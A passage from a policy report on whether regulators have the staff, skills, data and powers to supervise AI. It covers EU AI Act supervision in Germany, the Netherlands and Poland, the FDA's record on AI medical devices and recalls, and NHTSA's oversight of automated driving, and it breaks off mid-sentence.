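In March, the German government calculated a need for 43 posts. The Bundestag then widened the agency's advisory role, put it in charge of a register of high-risk AI in critical infrastructure, and made it responsible for AI at insurance brokers and similar intermediaries. Schäfer and colleagues estimated that these changes would require two more posts and 4 million euros in one-off costs spread over 2027 to 2030.

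These are the numbers the law requires, but it funds none of the posts. The committee's report left the details to later budget rounds. The digital ministry is to find the money for the agency, while the posts are to come from the budget plan of the "responsible" ministry. That is presumably the economics ministry, whose budget includes the agency.

By late August the posts had not appeared. According to *Aufsicht ohne Aufseher* (Moraht, 2026), the government planned no additional posts for the agency's work on digital services and platforms. Meanwhile, the agency had taken on the EU's Data Act and was about to take on a law on political advertising. Moraht called the gap between the planned posts and the calculated need huge.

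General cuts to federal staff make the gap harder to close. The draft budget law for 2027 would reduce federal posts by 2 per cent, somewhat less than the previous target, according to the Bundestag's August notice *Haushalt 2027* (2026). The network agency had 3,033 full-time equivalents in January, so a 2 per cent cut would mean losing about 61, more than the 45 it needs for AI. The government may exempt some posts, so the actual loss could be smaller.

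Money may be the lesser problem. In November the budget committee approved 1.52 billion euros for the digital ministry, 72 million more than the government had proposed, according to a second notice in the Bundestag's *Haushalt 2027* (2026) series. The AI law costs the federal level only about 16 million euros a year, which the ministry could plausibly afford, though it has many other projects. But its money does not create posts at an agency whose staff are paid from another ministry's budget.

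Most of the agency's existing staff are not AI specialists. The 34 people in the table presumably worked mainly on the Digital Services Act, because in January no law had yet given the agency any AI tasks. For that work it had hired lawyers, economists, IT specialists, social scientists and political scientists. The German government could not yet tell parliament what qualifications the AI staff would have. When MPs asked whether a smaller budget would weaken digital supervision, the government answered that the agency would manage through clear priorities, better processes and its own use of AI.

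Demand for the agency's advice was also still low. Its AI service desk, which opened in July 2025, drew about 50,000 page views by late January but only about 90 enquiries. Companies and public authorities sent 55 of these, about eight a month, and the most common were general questions about the Act. A handful of people can answer that many questions, but complaints and inspections will take much longer, and the desk's first months give little idea of how many there will be.

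### Ten to fourteen people per state

German states and municipalities bear about 33 million of the law's yearly cost of 49 million euros. The estimate for them was identical in March and June, although the federal estimate rose. Schäfer and colleagues give no number of posts for the states, but their federal figures allow a rough conversion from cost to posts. A specialist post at the four federal bodies in the table costs about 145,000 to 200,000 euros a year, depending on the body and on whether overheads are included.

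33.1 million ÷ 200,000 ≈ 165 posts

33.1 million ÷ 145,000 ≈ 230 posts

That is an average of 10 to 14 posts for each of the 16 states if they spend all the money on staff, with more in Bavaria and fewer in Bremen. The staff would have to cover AI in medical devices, lifts, pressure equipment and toys, as well as the systems that state and local offices use. A state with twelve posts could staff one good team, but under the "one authority, one product" principle it may have to divide the posts among several offices.

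The KI Bundesverband, Germany's AI industry association, doubted in February that every state data protection authority could provide the staff for effective supervision. Its main complaint in *Stellungnahme Referentenentwurf* (2026) was fragmentation, since a company selling school software nationwide might have to deal with 16 authorities. The association's members would like fewer supervisors, so it had a reason to stress the states' lack of staff. The conversion above still suggests that its doubt is reasonable for the smaller states.

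### What the AFM found when it tried

The Dutch financial markets authority (AFM) budgeted four full-time posts for AI supervision in its plan for 2025 to 2028. It then carried out an exploratory study and a few in-depth examinations of AI to gain experience. In June 2026 it told the finance minister that its earlier estimate had been too low and that it would need more people from 2027, but could not yet say how many. An estimate corrected after even limited practice deserves more weight than one made before any casework.

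The AFM would have to check the models that lenders use to decide who gets credit, including their tests for bias, explanations and documentation. It wrote that its existing product supervision gave it almost nothing to build on for this and that it had to develop new expertise. Financial supervisors work with data every day, so if the AFM has to start nearly from scratch, a lift or toy inspectorate probably does too.

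The same letter offers some support for sector supervision. The AFM considers the task feasible under certain conditions and assumes in its calculation that staff will need less time per case as they learn. It already knows the firms and has built a reporting desk for other incidents, so it would be extending a familiar process to AI. It plans to review its staffing in the third quarter of 2027, just before the rules on credit scoring apply.

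Several of the AFM's new tasks have little to do with examining models. It may have to approve test plans in advance, which it does not do under financial law, and help run a sandbox whose design it doesn't know yet. It must also agree with the central bank on which systems count as high-risk, because both supervise lenders under the same rule. It has four budgeted posts and expects to need cooperation agreements with the central bank, the data protection authority, the digital infrastructure inspectorate and the human rights institute.

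A small authority can partly make up for its size by publishing what it finds, since a public warning to one lender may lead others to check their own models. The AFM has found that its power under financial law to publish measures greatly helps its supervision. The Dutch bill did not give it this power for AI, and the AFM asked for it.

The AFM can also fund new posts more easily than most product inspectorates because it charges its costs to the firms it supervises. It expects to fit the extra posts into its current budget. Germany's financial supervisor is also funded by its industry, which is why the budget committee's report lists no posts for it. A food or device inspectorate that depends on a ministry's budget has to compete with schools and roads for the money to hire each new statistician.

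### Pay, hiring times and competition

Recruitment can be hard even for a well-known employer like the EU's AI Office. Its recent job advertisements offered $55,000 to $120,000 a year, at low tax rates. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Transformer that these would be good salaries in almost any other sector, but that they do not compete with what AI experts earn. Technical staff at the leading AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars.

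Hiring took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited, according to Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute. The Office could hire only EU citizens and was under pressure to balance nationalities. Siddhi Pal of interface said that the pool of European AI specialists is small and that many prefer the United States, or cities such as London, Paris and Amsterdam, to Brussels. The posts of head of the AI safety unit and lead scientific adviser were still vacant, although applications for the adviser's post had closed the previous December.

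Britain's AI Security Institute hired faster. It could pay more than normal civil service rates and take people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles, and its founders had freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy. At least two AI Office employees moved there in 2025. This is some evidence that governments can recruit AI specialists if they change their rules. But the institute studies the most advanced models, and that work probably attracts people who would not apply to a sector regulator such as a pressure equipment inspectorate.

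The AI Office also appears to have grown more slowly than planned. In the autumn of 2025 it had more than 125 staff and wanted 35 more by the end of the year. In early 2026 interface still cited a figure of more than 125, from a Commission page updated in January. The Office may have grown somewhat, but it is unlikely to have reached 160 without anyone updating the figure.

Sector regulators seek few of the same people as the AI Office. A statistician who can plan a test of an X-ray tool is more likely to leave for an insurer or a drug company than for an AI laboratory, and the pay gap between regulators and those employers is much smaller. The German estimate is about 110,000 euros a year in direct staff costs for each specialist post at the network agency, presumably including pension and insurance contributions. That may be enough for an experienced statistician, but it won't attract a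 leading machine-learning engineer.

Timing is a bigger worry, because so many authorities have to recruit for the same starting date. If the four German federal bodies filled the posts in the table, they would hire 71 people, and the states might hire two or three times as many. If the network agency gets a post in the 2027 budget, advertises it in February, takes six months to select someone, and the successful candidate must give three months' notice, the new employee starts in November, a month before the rules for high-risk uses apply. An authority that gets its posts a year later will spend the first year of supervision recruiting.

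Poland cut its authority's ten-year budget from 448 to about 278 million złoty. Planned staff fell by a smaller proportion, so the budget per post dropped by about 11 per cent. That makes it harder for the authority to outbid other employers for the scarce specialists on whom the case for a single commission rested.

### What the headcounts hide

Counting AI posts probably understates what sector regulators can do. A device inspector who has taken an AI course and spends one day a week on software doesn't appear in any of these numbers. Ten such inspectors at one authority add up to two full-time posts, and they also know medical devices. Nobody seems to collect figures on this part-time work, although states could include them in their reports under Article 70(6).

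Staff totals for specialist bodies tend to overstate their technical expertise. The AI Office's 125 staff include people working on policy, research funding and international relations. Only a little over a third of the staff at Britain's AI Security Institute are technical. The German estimate divides posts by civil service grade, with 24 of the network agency's 35.2 specialist posts in the highest career group. That group normally requires a master's degree, but the degree could be in law rather than statistics, so an authority could fill all 45 posts without hiring anyone who can test a model.

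Some expertise comes from unpaid advisers. Poland's commission will have an advisory council of 9 to 15 members nominated by universities, companies, trade unions and others. They serve for two years without pay and may bring in further experts, but the commission does not have to follow their opinions. The council can warn the commission about a new kind of risk, but it is unlikely to spend weeks going through a manufacturer's test data, especially if a member's employer competes with the manufacturer.

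Equipment also limits what specialists can do. ZITiS would get 850,000 euros to buy powerful workstations and analysis software for its eight people. The network agency would have 6.5 million euros a year for running costs, largely IT systems, the sandbox and the link to the EU database. The AFM could not yet estimate its IT costs. A data scientist at a small inspectorate can do little more than read reports if the inspectorate has nowhere to store and process a hospital's image archive.

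Newer authorities have also had less time to hire and train staff. Spain created its agency in 2023, and about two years later it had some 30 staff. Poland expects its unit to reach 70 by 2027, within about a year of the law taking effect. Even if Poland hires that much faster than Spain did, many of the 70 will still be new to the job when the first high-risk cases arrive.

### How far the posts go

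Comparing the number of these posts with the workload gives a rough idea of what authorities could examine. The Polish commission has to cover eleven product laws and eight areas of sensitive use, for a total of 19 fields.

| Authority | Posts | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland's AI commission | 70 planned | 19 fields | 3.7 posts per field |
| German network agency, specialist posts | 35.2 calculated | 16 states | 2.2 posts per state |
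| German states | 165 to 230, estimated from costs | 16 states | 10 to 14 posts per state |
| AFM, all firms | 4 budgeted | About 6,940 firms | One post per 1,735 firms |
| AFM, lenders only | 4 budgeted | About 145 lenders | One post per 36 lenders |

The AFM's ratio of posts to firms depends heavily on which firms are counted, as its two rows show. The AFM licenses about 6,600 firms and will also check some AI rules at about 340 banks, insurers and pension funds that the central bank licenses. Most of the 6,600 are financial advisers and brokers, and the AFM doesn't know how many of them use AI that the Act covers. The roughly 85 consumer lenders and 60 mortgage lenders are the most likely to have a credit-scoring model, so the ratio of one post to 36 firms better reflects the workload for high-risk systems.

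How long a case takes matters as much. Suppose a thorough examination of one AI system takes three people four months, or one person-year of work. With its four posts, the AFM could then examine four systems a year if those staff did nothing else, and would need 36 years to examine one system at each of the 145 lenders. If half of Poland's 70 staff did this work, they could complete 35 examinations a year, or fewer than two per field. The German network agency could complete more than that only if its specialists neglected the complaints office, the sandbox and the product inspectorates that rely on their advice.

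A supervisor of this size can act on serious complaints and examine a few other systems each year, so how it picks those systems matters more than a few extra staff. If the AFM used all four examinations on lenders that customers had complained about, it would miss a model that wrongly rejects people who never learn why. It could reserve one of the four for a randomly chosen lender, which would also begin to show how common such faults are among lenders that nobody complains about.

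## How health regulators have handled AI

Health regulators have dealt with AI for longer than any other sector regulators, so their record is the best available test of the three positions. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, which has no AI law that applies across sectors. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) supervises medical AI under the same law as pacemakers and surgical masks. Its record shows what a sector regulator can manage with its own AI specialists and thirty years of practice, but not whether the EU AI Act will work.

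### Clearance by comparison

The FDA authorised its first AI device in 1995. By September 2026 its public list had grown to 1,614 devices, up from 1,451 a year earlier, according to Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. About three quarters of them are for radiology. None of the listed devices uses generative AI, although many patients now ask general chatbots about their symptoms.

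Of the 1,614 devices, 1,553 reached the market through a procedure called 510(k). The manufacturer has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, but not that it helps patients. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) lists what the FDA compares: intended use, technology and test results. A company with new software for spotting lung nodules would compare it with an older program that does the same job. If that program was itself cleared by comparison with a still older one, weak evidence for the oldest product can carry over to the newer ones. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) makes this criticism. Only 61 AI devices have gone through the more demanding procedures for novel and high-risk devices.

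AI devices also change after clearance, because manufacturers retrain their models. Device law is designed for products that stay largely the same, so a manufacturer generally had to send the FDA a new submission for each important change. In 2022 Congress authorised an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer says in advance what it will change and how it will test the result.

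A maker of X-ray software that expects hospitals to buy new scanners could submit a plan to the FDA for updating its model. Under the plan, it would retrain the model on images from each new scanner, test it on images not used in training, and release the update only if the detection rate stays above 90 per cent. Once the FDA has accepted the plan, the maker can release updates that meet this threshold without another submission. Extending the software to children would fall outside the plan and require a new one.

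These plans save work for manufacturers and the FDA, but the reviewer has to judge whether a test will be good enough for a model that doesn't exist yet. That takes more AI expertise than comparing two finished products. If the reviewer accepts a weak test, the FDA may not look at the device again until something goes wrong.

### The FDA's AI staff and the cuts of 2025

The FDA shares experts within the agency, somewhat as Germany is arranging to do between agencies. Its device centre has reviewers for each type of product and a Digital Health Center of Excellence. The FDA's *Digital Health Center of Excellence Services* lists providing scientific expertise to the whole agency among the center's tasks.

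The FDA does not seem to publish the unit's headcount, but reports of the February 2025 dismissals give some idea of its size. Stempniak's *Imaging industry lobbying group criticizes FDA staffing cuts* cites a report by the news site STAT that the cuts covered 10 of the 40 people who reviewed imaging devices and 40 people on a team tied to AI research. The government soon reversed some of the cuts. Two of the three people dismissed from the digital health office got their jobs back, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA works to reverse layoffs, rehire lost staff*. SC Media, citing the *New York Times*, reported that 12 staff who approve medical AI software were reinstated. These figures suggest that dozens of specialists, not hundreds, were handling AI at an agency that had by then authorised about 1,100 AI devices.

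The device centre as a whole had 2,260 staff in 2024. MedTech Dive cites an estimate by the news organisation ProPublica that the centre had lost about 22 per cent of them by August 2025, which would be roughly 500 people. The centre then left its staff total out of its annual report.

The centre authorised 124 novel devices in 2025, up from 120 in 2024, and said it was on course to meet its main review deadlines. By Mesko's count, authorisations of AI devices rose from 235 to 335. But the centre published only 21 guidance documents, down from 38.

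It is harder to establish whether the reviews are as good as before. Lawyers who represent manufacturers told MedTech Dive in 2026 that the FDA's letters about faulty applications had become less detailed, and that new reviewers had overturned their predecessors' positions. The agency advised one company on how to analyse its AI's performance, then changed its expectations a year later. These accounts come from interested parties, but they fit a prediction by Scott Whitaker, the head of the device makers' lobby. He warned in February 2025 that non-experts would end up reviewing AI and would make slower and perhaps overly cautious decisions. Sean Boyd, a former FDA office director, says new reviewers need two to three years of training, so the centre can't quickly make up for the loss.

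Device makers help pay for the centre through user fees, under an agreement that also sets hiring targets. Whitaker complained that the dismissals hit people hired under that agreement. Industry funding makes it easier for the Dutch financial markets authority to add posts, but it evidently doesn't protect posts funded this way from a government that wants to cut them.

### Recalls

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tracks the 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Manufacturers recalled 43 of them, or 4.8 per cent, and half of those recalls came within about 15 months of authorisation. In the United States a recall can be a correction as well as a removal, so a recalled AI device may stay in use after a software fix.

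| Group of devices | Number | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Public record shows a clinical study | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| Public record shows no clinical study | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information on clinical studies | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |
| Software only | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |

Devices without a clinical study were three times as likely to be recalled in the raw data, but the gap shrinks sharply after adjusting for other differences between the devices. For a typical radiology device with no reported problems, Ren and colleagues estimate a 4.9 per cent chance of recall within a year without a clinical study and 3.7 per cent with one. The uncertainty ranges overlap almost completely (1.6 to 16.8 per cent and 1.2 to 12.7 per cent). Combining software with hardware had a much clearer effect, raising the hazard of recall more than fourfold. However,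 a scanner with AI also has cables and motors that can fail, and the recall counts don't show which part failed.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) found a stronger link between missing validation and recalls in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. They matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and identified 60 devices with 182 recalls, counting a fault once for each product it affected. The odds of recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation (range 1.6 to 4.7). The study adjusted for the type of manufacturer, the year and the medical specialty, but not for whether the device included hardware, which may explain part of the difference from Ren's result.

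They also found that diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the 182 recalls, so wrong results were a more common reason than physical defects. Of the recalls, 43 per cent came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. Faults that appear that early were probably there when the FDA cleared the product.

*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) found reported clinical studies for 13 of the 43 recalled devices. The public summaries included details of the study's design for four of these, results by age for two and results by sex for one. FDA reviewers may have seen more, but a hospital choosing a product has only the summary, and usually can't tell from it whether the software works as well for women as for men.

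### Reports that leave out the AI

Recall figures include only the faults that somebody noticed. To find faults, the FDA relies heavily on MAUDE, a database where manufacturers, hospitals and the public report deaths, injuries and malfunctions. Officials told the US government's audit office that they review 2 to 4 million of these reports a year, for devices of all kinds.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 943 reports in the FDA's MAUDE database from 2010 to 2023 to AI devices. More than 98 per cent concerned fewer than five products, mainly a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose meter with an app. These may be poor products, or their makers may be more conscientious about reporting. Nobody can tell which, because the database doesn't record how often people use each device.

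Many reports lacked basic facts, especially those on AI devices. None of the 943 reports on AI devices recorded where the event happened. In 73 per cent it was unclear whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43 per cent for devices generally. The two reports classed as deaths both came from users' families, who did not blame the glucose meter.

Even complete forms would be of limited help with AI, because they are suited to reporting malfunctions, such as a pump that stops. They have no good category for software that works less well on one hospital's patients than on those it was trained on, or that has become less accurate as the patients changed. In both cases the device is working as its maker built it, so there is no malfunction to report.

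Ren and colleagues found no matching report in MAUDE and no matching safety notice in Europe for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. They searched by product and company name, so they may have missed some matches. Even so, an inspector who had watched only these sources would probably have had no warning of about half of the recalls.

The FDA depends on companies to find faults. GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), an audit covering all devices, reports that manufacturers identified the problem in 96 per cent of the 3,934 recalls from fiscal years 2020 to 2024. The FDA identified it in nearly all the others.

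### The Epic sepsis model

This dependence is worst with software that never went through the FDA. Epic, the largest American supplier of hospital record systems, offered its customers a model that alerted staff to possible sepsis, a reaction to infection that can quickly become fatal. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before anyone outside the company had published a large test.

In a 2021 study, researchers at the University of Michigan's hospital compared the scores from Epic's sepsis model with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. At the alert level they tested, the model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67 per cent. It still raised alerts in 6,971 stays, so staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Epic had reported that a patient with sepsis would get a higher score than one without it in 76 to 83 per cent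 of comparisons. In Michigan the figure was 63 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

As with the X-ray test described earlier, the researchers didn't need to examine the model's inner workings. A regulator with access to its scores and the patients' records could have done the same analysis.

The FDA was the obvious regulator to supervise the model, but a 2016 law exempts some decision-support software from its oversight. Software qualifies only if, among other conditions, a health professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A score from a proprietary model arguably fails that condition, but software companies had to judge this for themselves, and the FDA had not yet settled its own interpretation when hospitals began using the model.

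Epic reworked its sepsis model in 2022. FDA guidance that year listed software that raises an alarm for sepsis as a device, and in 2024 the agency authorised another company's AI sepsis test. The guidance isn't binding, though, and the Congressional Research Service describes the FDA's latest update to it as part of a somewhat deregulatory approach. A vendor with a similar product may now find it easier to argue that the FDA has no authority over it. Even if the FDA did have authority, it would learn of a failure like Epic's only if someone compared the alerts with the patients' outcomes.

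### Europe's device authorities

The EU would almost certainly treat a program like Epic's as a medical device, because its device law covers software that predicts disease. Software that guides diagnosis or treatment normally needs a notified body's assessment, so an outside expert would have read the clinical evidence before any hospital bought the program. The gap in scope that let Epic's model through is therefore much narrower in the EU. An assessor might still have passed the model, since the manufacturer supplies the evidence and Epic's own figures looked good.

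Once devices are on sale, European authorities have much the same problem as the FDA. They rely on manufacturers' incident reports and on field safety notices, in which manufacturers tell users about a fault and its correction. Ren and colleagues found 179 such notices about the devices in their American sample on the websites of 18 European regulators. In the United States, manufacturers recalled seven of the 25 devices that appeared only in the European notices and six of the 36 that appeared only in MAUDE. The numbers are small, but American and European regulators could clearly learn something from each other's files.

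AI devices are hard to find in regulators' databases because the standard device names have no code for AI. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a search of databases in several countries. The researchers had to devise a separate search for each database and screen many results by hand. Automated text analysis was not accurate enough to replace manual screening. The EU's common device database did not yet have its incident-reporting module. An inspectorate that wanted to count the faults hospitals had seen in AI devices that year would have had to do similar work itself.

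The Digital Omnibus will do little to fill this gap soon. The AI Act's high-risk rules generally won't apply to devices already on sale in August 2028, so most AI in European hospitals will probably stay under device law alone for several years. Inspectorates' work under that law will matter more than their new powers.

The Commission's power to trim AI Act requirements that device law already covers could also affect data from hospitals, because it extends to the rules on logs, the automatic records of what a system did. It does not extend to the Act's separate duty to monitor products after sale. A manufacturer could argue that its monitoring under device law makes the logging rules unnecessary. But a monitoring report contains what the manufacturer chose to analyse, whereas logs would let an inspector redo the comparison that the Michigan researchers made. It would be better for the Commission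 to leave the logging rules unchanged.

European authorities have said little publicly about their own AI capacity. The Dutch health inspectorate (IGJ) does not appear to have published how many of its staff can assess AI. The closest thing to an official statement is the digital infrastructure inspectorate's remark, mentioned earlier, that no regulator in its working group could supervise AI alone. Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, doesn't seem to publish a staff figure either. It has acknowledged that it needs to learn, and set up a testing scheme, the AI Airlock, partly to do so. Since June 2025, medical device manufacturers in Great Britain have also had stricter duties to collect data on their devices in use.

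Harvey (2026) observes in *Sharp focus* that Britain, the EU and the United States all moved their oversight of medical AI in 2026 from approval towards monitoring in real-world use. He expects patients to benefit only if someone enforces the monitoring and pays for it. The limited evidence on staff at the IGJ and the MHRA does not show that either regulator could enforce it.

### Missing skill, missing powers or missing data

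These failures stem more from missing data than from a lack of AI skill. The Michigan researchers found the fault in Epic's model with ordinary statistics because they had the patients' records, which the FDA lacked. A central AI authority would have had the same problem, and its engineers would have known no more than the FDA about where the events in MAUDE's 943 reports took place. Hospitals hold the data that could show whether an AI device works, but regulators do not routinely receive those data under American or European law.

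The FDA is seeking outside help to monitor AI devices. In November 2026 the head of ECRI, an American patient-safety nonprofit, announced an FDA contract to develop a way of measuring how AI devices perform in hospitals over time. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reported that he gave no timetable or price and was still looking for hospitals to take part. ECRI also now accepts reports of AI incidents through its network for reporting device problems. If the measurements work, a regulator with few AI specialists could monitor hundreds of products by investigating only those whose performance had declined.

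Gaps in the FDA's legal powers also mattered, mainly because of the exemption for decision-support software. The agency has other powers that it does not use. It has not ordered a device recall since 1992, though companies may recall devices voluntarily partly because they know it could order them to. GAO found a smaller gap. According to FDA officials, the agency can't make manufacturers follow its recommendations on how to carry out certain recalls. The FDA clears some devices without a clinical study because the legal standard is equivalence, not because reviewers fail to notice that a study is missing. Congress apparently suspects further gaps, since it ordered the FDA to report which new powers it needs to monitor AI devices in use. Some in the field maintain that its existing powers are enough.

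A general staff shortage is easier to document than a shortage of AI specialists. FDA officials told the auditors that they lacked enough staff to close recalls within their three-month target. Lee and colleagues found 108 of the 182 AI recalls still open, 20 of them after more than three years. These open recalls need someone to check that hospitals received the correction, which an inspector can do without understanding the model.

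The recall studies can't show whether AI expertise makes clearance safer, because they end in 2024, before the cuts, and so only cover a period when the FDA had its specialists. Ren and colleagues found that problems with how people used the devices were associated with a higher risk of recall. This suggests that knowledge of hospitals is at least as valuable as knowledge of models, but the uncertainty range around the estimate just includes no effect.

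Recall counts could provide a rough test of whether the cuts have weakened the FDA's reviews. In Lee and colleagues' data, about 3.4 per cent of AI devices had a recall within a year of clearance. At that rate, the 335 devices that the FDA authorised in 2025 should produce about 11 recalls in their first year. A count near 20 would be hard to explain by chance and would suggest that reviewers had begun to miss problems that their predecessors caught. The last of these devices completes its first year this month, so researchers could soon do the count.

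## How transport regulators have handled automated driving and flight software

The FDA often can't tell from a device report whether AI played any part. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) partly addressed that problem for American roads in 2021, when it ordered companies to report crashes in which automated driving software was switched on. In aviation, evidence comes from the official inquiries that followed two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people. The inquiries examined in public what the regulator had known about the aircraft's software.

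### Makers certify, the agency investigates

In the United States, carmakers declare that their own cars meet the federal safety standards, which cover things like brakes, mirrors and airbags. No authority approves a new model before it goes on sale, but NHTSA checks afterwards. If the agency finds a defect that poses an unreasonable safety risk, it can require a recall, which for software often means an over-the-air update.

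None of the standards tests how well software drives. NHTSA began work on a framework for measuring that in 2020 and was still analysing comments on it in July 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026) reports one finished rule on automated vehicles since 2018 and ten in development. Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, wants tests of "behavioral competencies" for self-driving cars in force before President Trump's term ends, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

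Tesla's Cybercab shows how self-certification works in practice. The car has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. On 3 September 2026 Tesla put a small number into commercial service in Austin, Texas, and told NHTSA that they met every applicable standard. The agency opened an audit the same day. In the audit notice, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), investigators ask how much the certification relied on Tesla's own view that some standards did not apply. A regulator that approves cars before sale would have had to settle that question before the Cybercab entered service.

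The crash-reporting order partly makes up for the missing approval. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires the companies it names to report any crash that caused certain damage or injury if an automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of it. For driver-assistance systems, which a human has to supervise, they must report only more serious crashes. Companies must report even if they dispute the facts. Hospitals report a device when somebody suspects a malfunction, but car companies must report because the software was on, which the car often records.

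The data still have large gaps. Companies don't have to state how many vehicles they run or how far these drive, so nobody can calculate crash rates from the reports alone. A carmaker whose cars transmit little data may never learn of a crash, which makes rivals with better data look worse. NHTSA sees the full reports, but companies can ask it to withhold from the public the software version, the description of the crash, and whether the car was in conditions it was designed for. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) and *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describe fatal crashes this autumn in which Tesla reported that its system was engaged. The public records of these crashes were redacted.

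An amendment that took effect in June 2025 gives companies five days to report the most severe crashes and narrows what they must report. Consumer Reports objected that companies no longer have to report a crash with driver assistance engaged just because the car had to be towed away.

### Fifteen years of audits

Auditors questioned NHTSA's expertise long before robotaxis. After Toyota's recalls over unintended acceleration, the transport department's inspector general made ten recommendations in 2011, partly to ensure that NHTSA's defects office had the staff and skills it needed (Behm, 2016). GAO's *Automated Technologies* (2020) found that the department had identified most of the skills needed to oversee automated vehicles, trains and aircraft but had not fully checked whether its staff had them. By January 2026 the department still had not assessed its skills gaps. Officials were waiting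 for a workforce planner and gave no date for the assessment.

NHTSA's defects office grew from 54 to 88 people between 2016 and 2021, yet it opened about 17 preliminary investigations a year, one fewer than before. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023) also examined 27 investigations from 2018 and 2019, of which 26 had missed their deadlines. Preliminary investigations, which should take 120 days, had been open for an average of 617 days. Few of the reported causes had anything to do with AI. Staff blamed heavy correspondence, slow approvals by managers, and waiting for manufacturers to answer. The auditors also cited poor record-keeping and weak supervision.

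The 2025 staff cuts directly reduced AI expertise at NHTSA. In February the government dismissed three of the seven people who oversaw automated-vehicle safety, according to Planetizen's *NHTSA Cuts Could Make Roads More Dangerous* (2025), which cites the *Washington Post*. One dismissed engineer said that very few people in the federal government had understood the technology and that now almost none did. The engineer had just lost a job, which may have influenced this view, but even a team of seven is small. An agency spokesman told Fortune (2025) that NHTSA had kept the posts critical to its mission.

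Elon Musk, who led the government's cost-cutting, also runs Tesla, which NHTSA was investigating. The published accounts don't establish that this influenced who was dismissed. Engadget's *Elon Musk's DOGE reportedly cuts staff at agency* notes that several members of the team were new to government, and recent hires were the easiest to dismiss.

Departures then spread across the agency. NHTSA had 772 employees at the end of May 2025 and was shrinking to 555, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026) reports that it had 554 in January 2026. NHTSA continued to open investigations, and four of the eight inquiries in the next table date from after the cuts began.

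### What NHTSA has investigated

The table lists eight of the agency's main inquiries into automated driving. Autopilot and Full Self-Driving are Tesla's driver-assistance systems, and Waymo is Alphabet's robotaxi company.

| Opened | Company and subject | Vehicles | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Tesla, Autopilot | About 765,000 | Crashes into stopped emergency vehicles |
| October 2023 | Cruise, driving near pedestrians | About 600 | Injury reports and public videos |
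| May 2024 | Waymo, collisions and traffic violations | 444 | 22 incident reports |
| October 2024 | Tesla, Full Self-Driving in poor visibility | About 2.4 million | Four crashes |
| October 2025 | Tesla, Full Self-Driving breaking traffic law | 2.88 million | 58 reports, including 14 crashes |
| September 2026 | Tesla, Cybercab certification | About 1,000 | Start of commercial service |
| October 2026 | Tesla, robotaxis speeding in school zones | About 1,000 | A petition with three video links |
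| November 2026 | Waymo, passing stopped school buses | 2,895 | Violations after a recall |

The Autopilot inquiry led to a recall of about two million cars in December 2023, 28 months after it began. Tesla added warnings meant to keep drivers attentive. By the time NHTSA closed the case in April 2024, it had linked Autopilot to hundreds of crashes, at least 13 of them fatal, according to a senator quoted in Transportation Today's *Congress members warn ‘gutting’ NHTSA puts Americans at risk*. The agency immediately opened another inquiry into whether the fix worked, because cars with the update had also crashed. It closed the 2024 Waymo case in July 2025, after the company recalled its software.

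The October 2025 inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving began with a pattern that an inspector could recognise without examining the software. In six crashes, a Tesla had entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle, and four of them caused injuries, according to a Xinhua report republished by Sina as *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026).

NHTSA also sends teams to study individual crashes. The Straits Times reports in *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026) that the agency has opened nearly 50 of these special investigations since 2016 into Tesla crashes in which driver assistance was suspected. The most recent began in June, after a car hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. Behm told Congress in *Oversight of Department of Transportation Programs and Activities* (2026) that the programme needed better procedures for collecting data.

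The school-bus case comes closest to testing the agency's technical skill. American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, but some Waymo cars slowed or stopped and then drove past. Waymo recalled the software in December 2025 and said all its cars had received the fix in November. Most of the incidents NHTSA is now reviewing happened after that (Coglianese, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six, while Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*).

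Under American law the maker designs the repair, and NHTSA doesn't have to approve it before cars receive it. The agency could park a bus on a test track, but rare faults are hard to catch that way. Suppose the car wrongly passes one stopped bus in 1,000. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one failure, testers would need n passes, where

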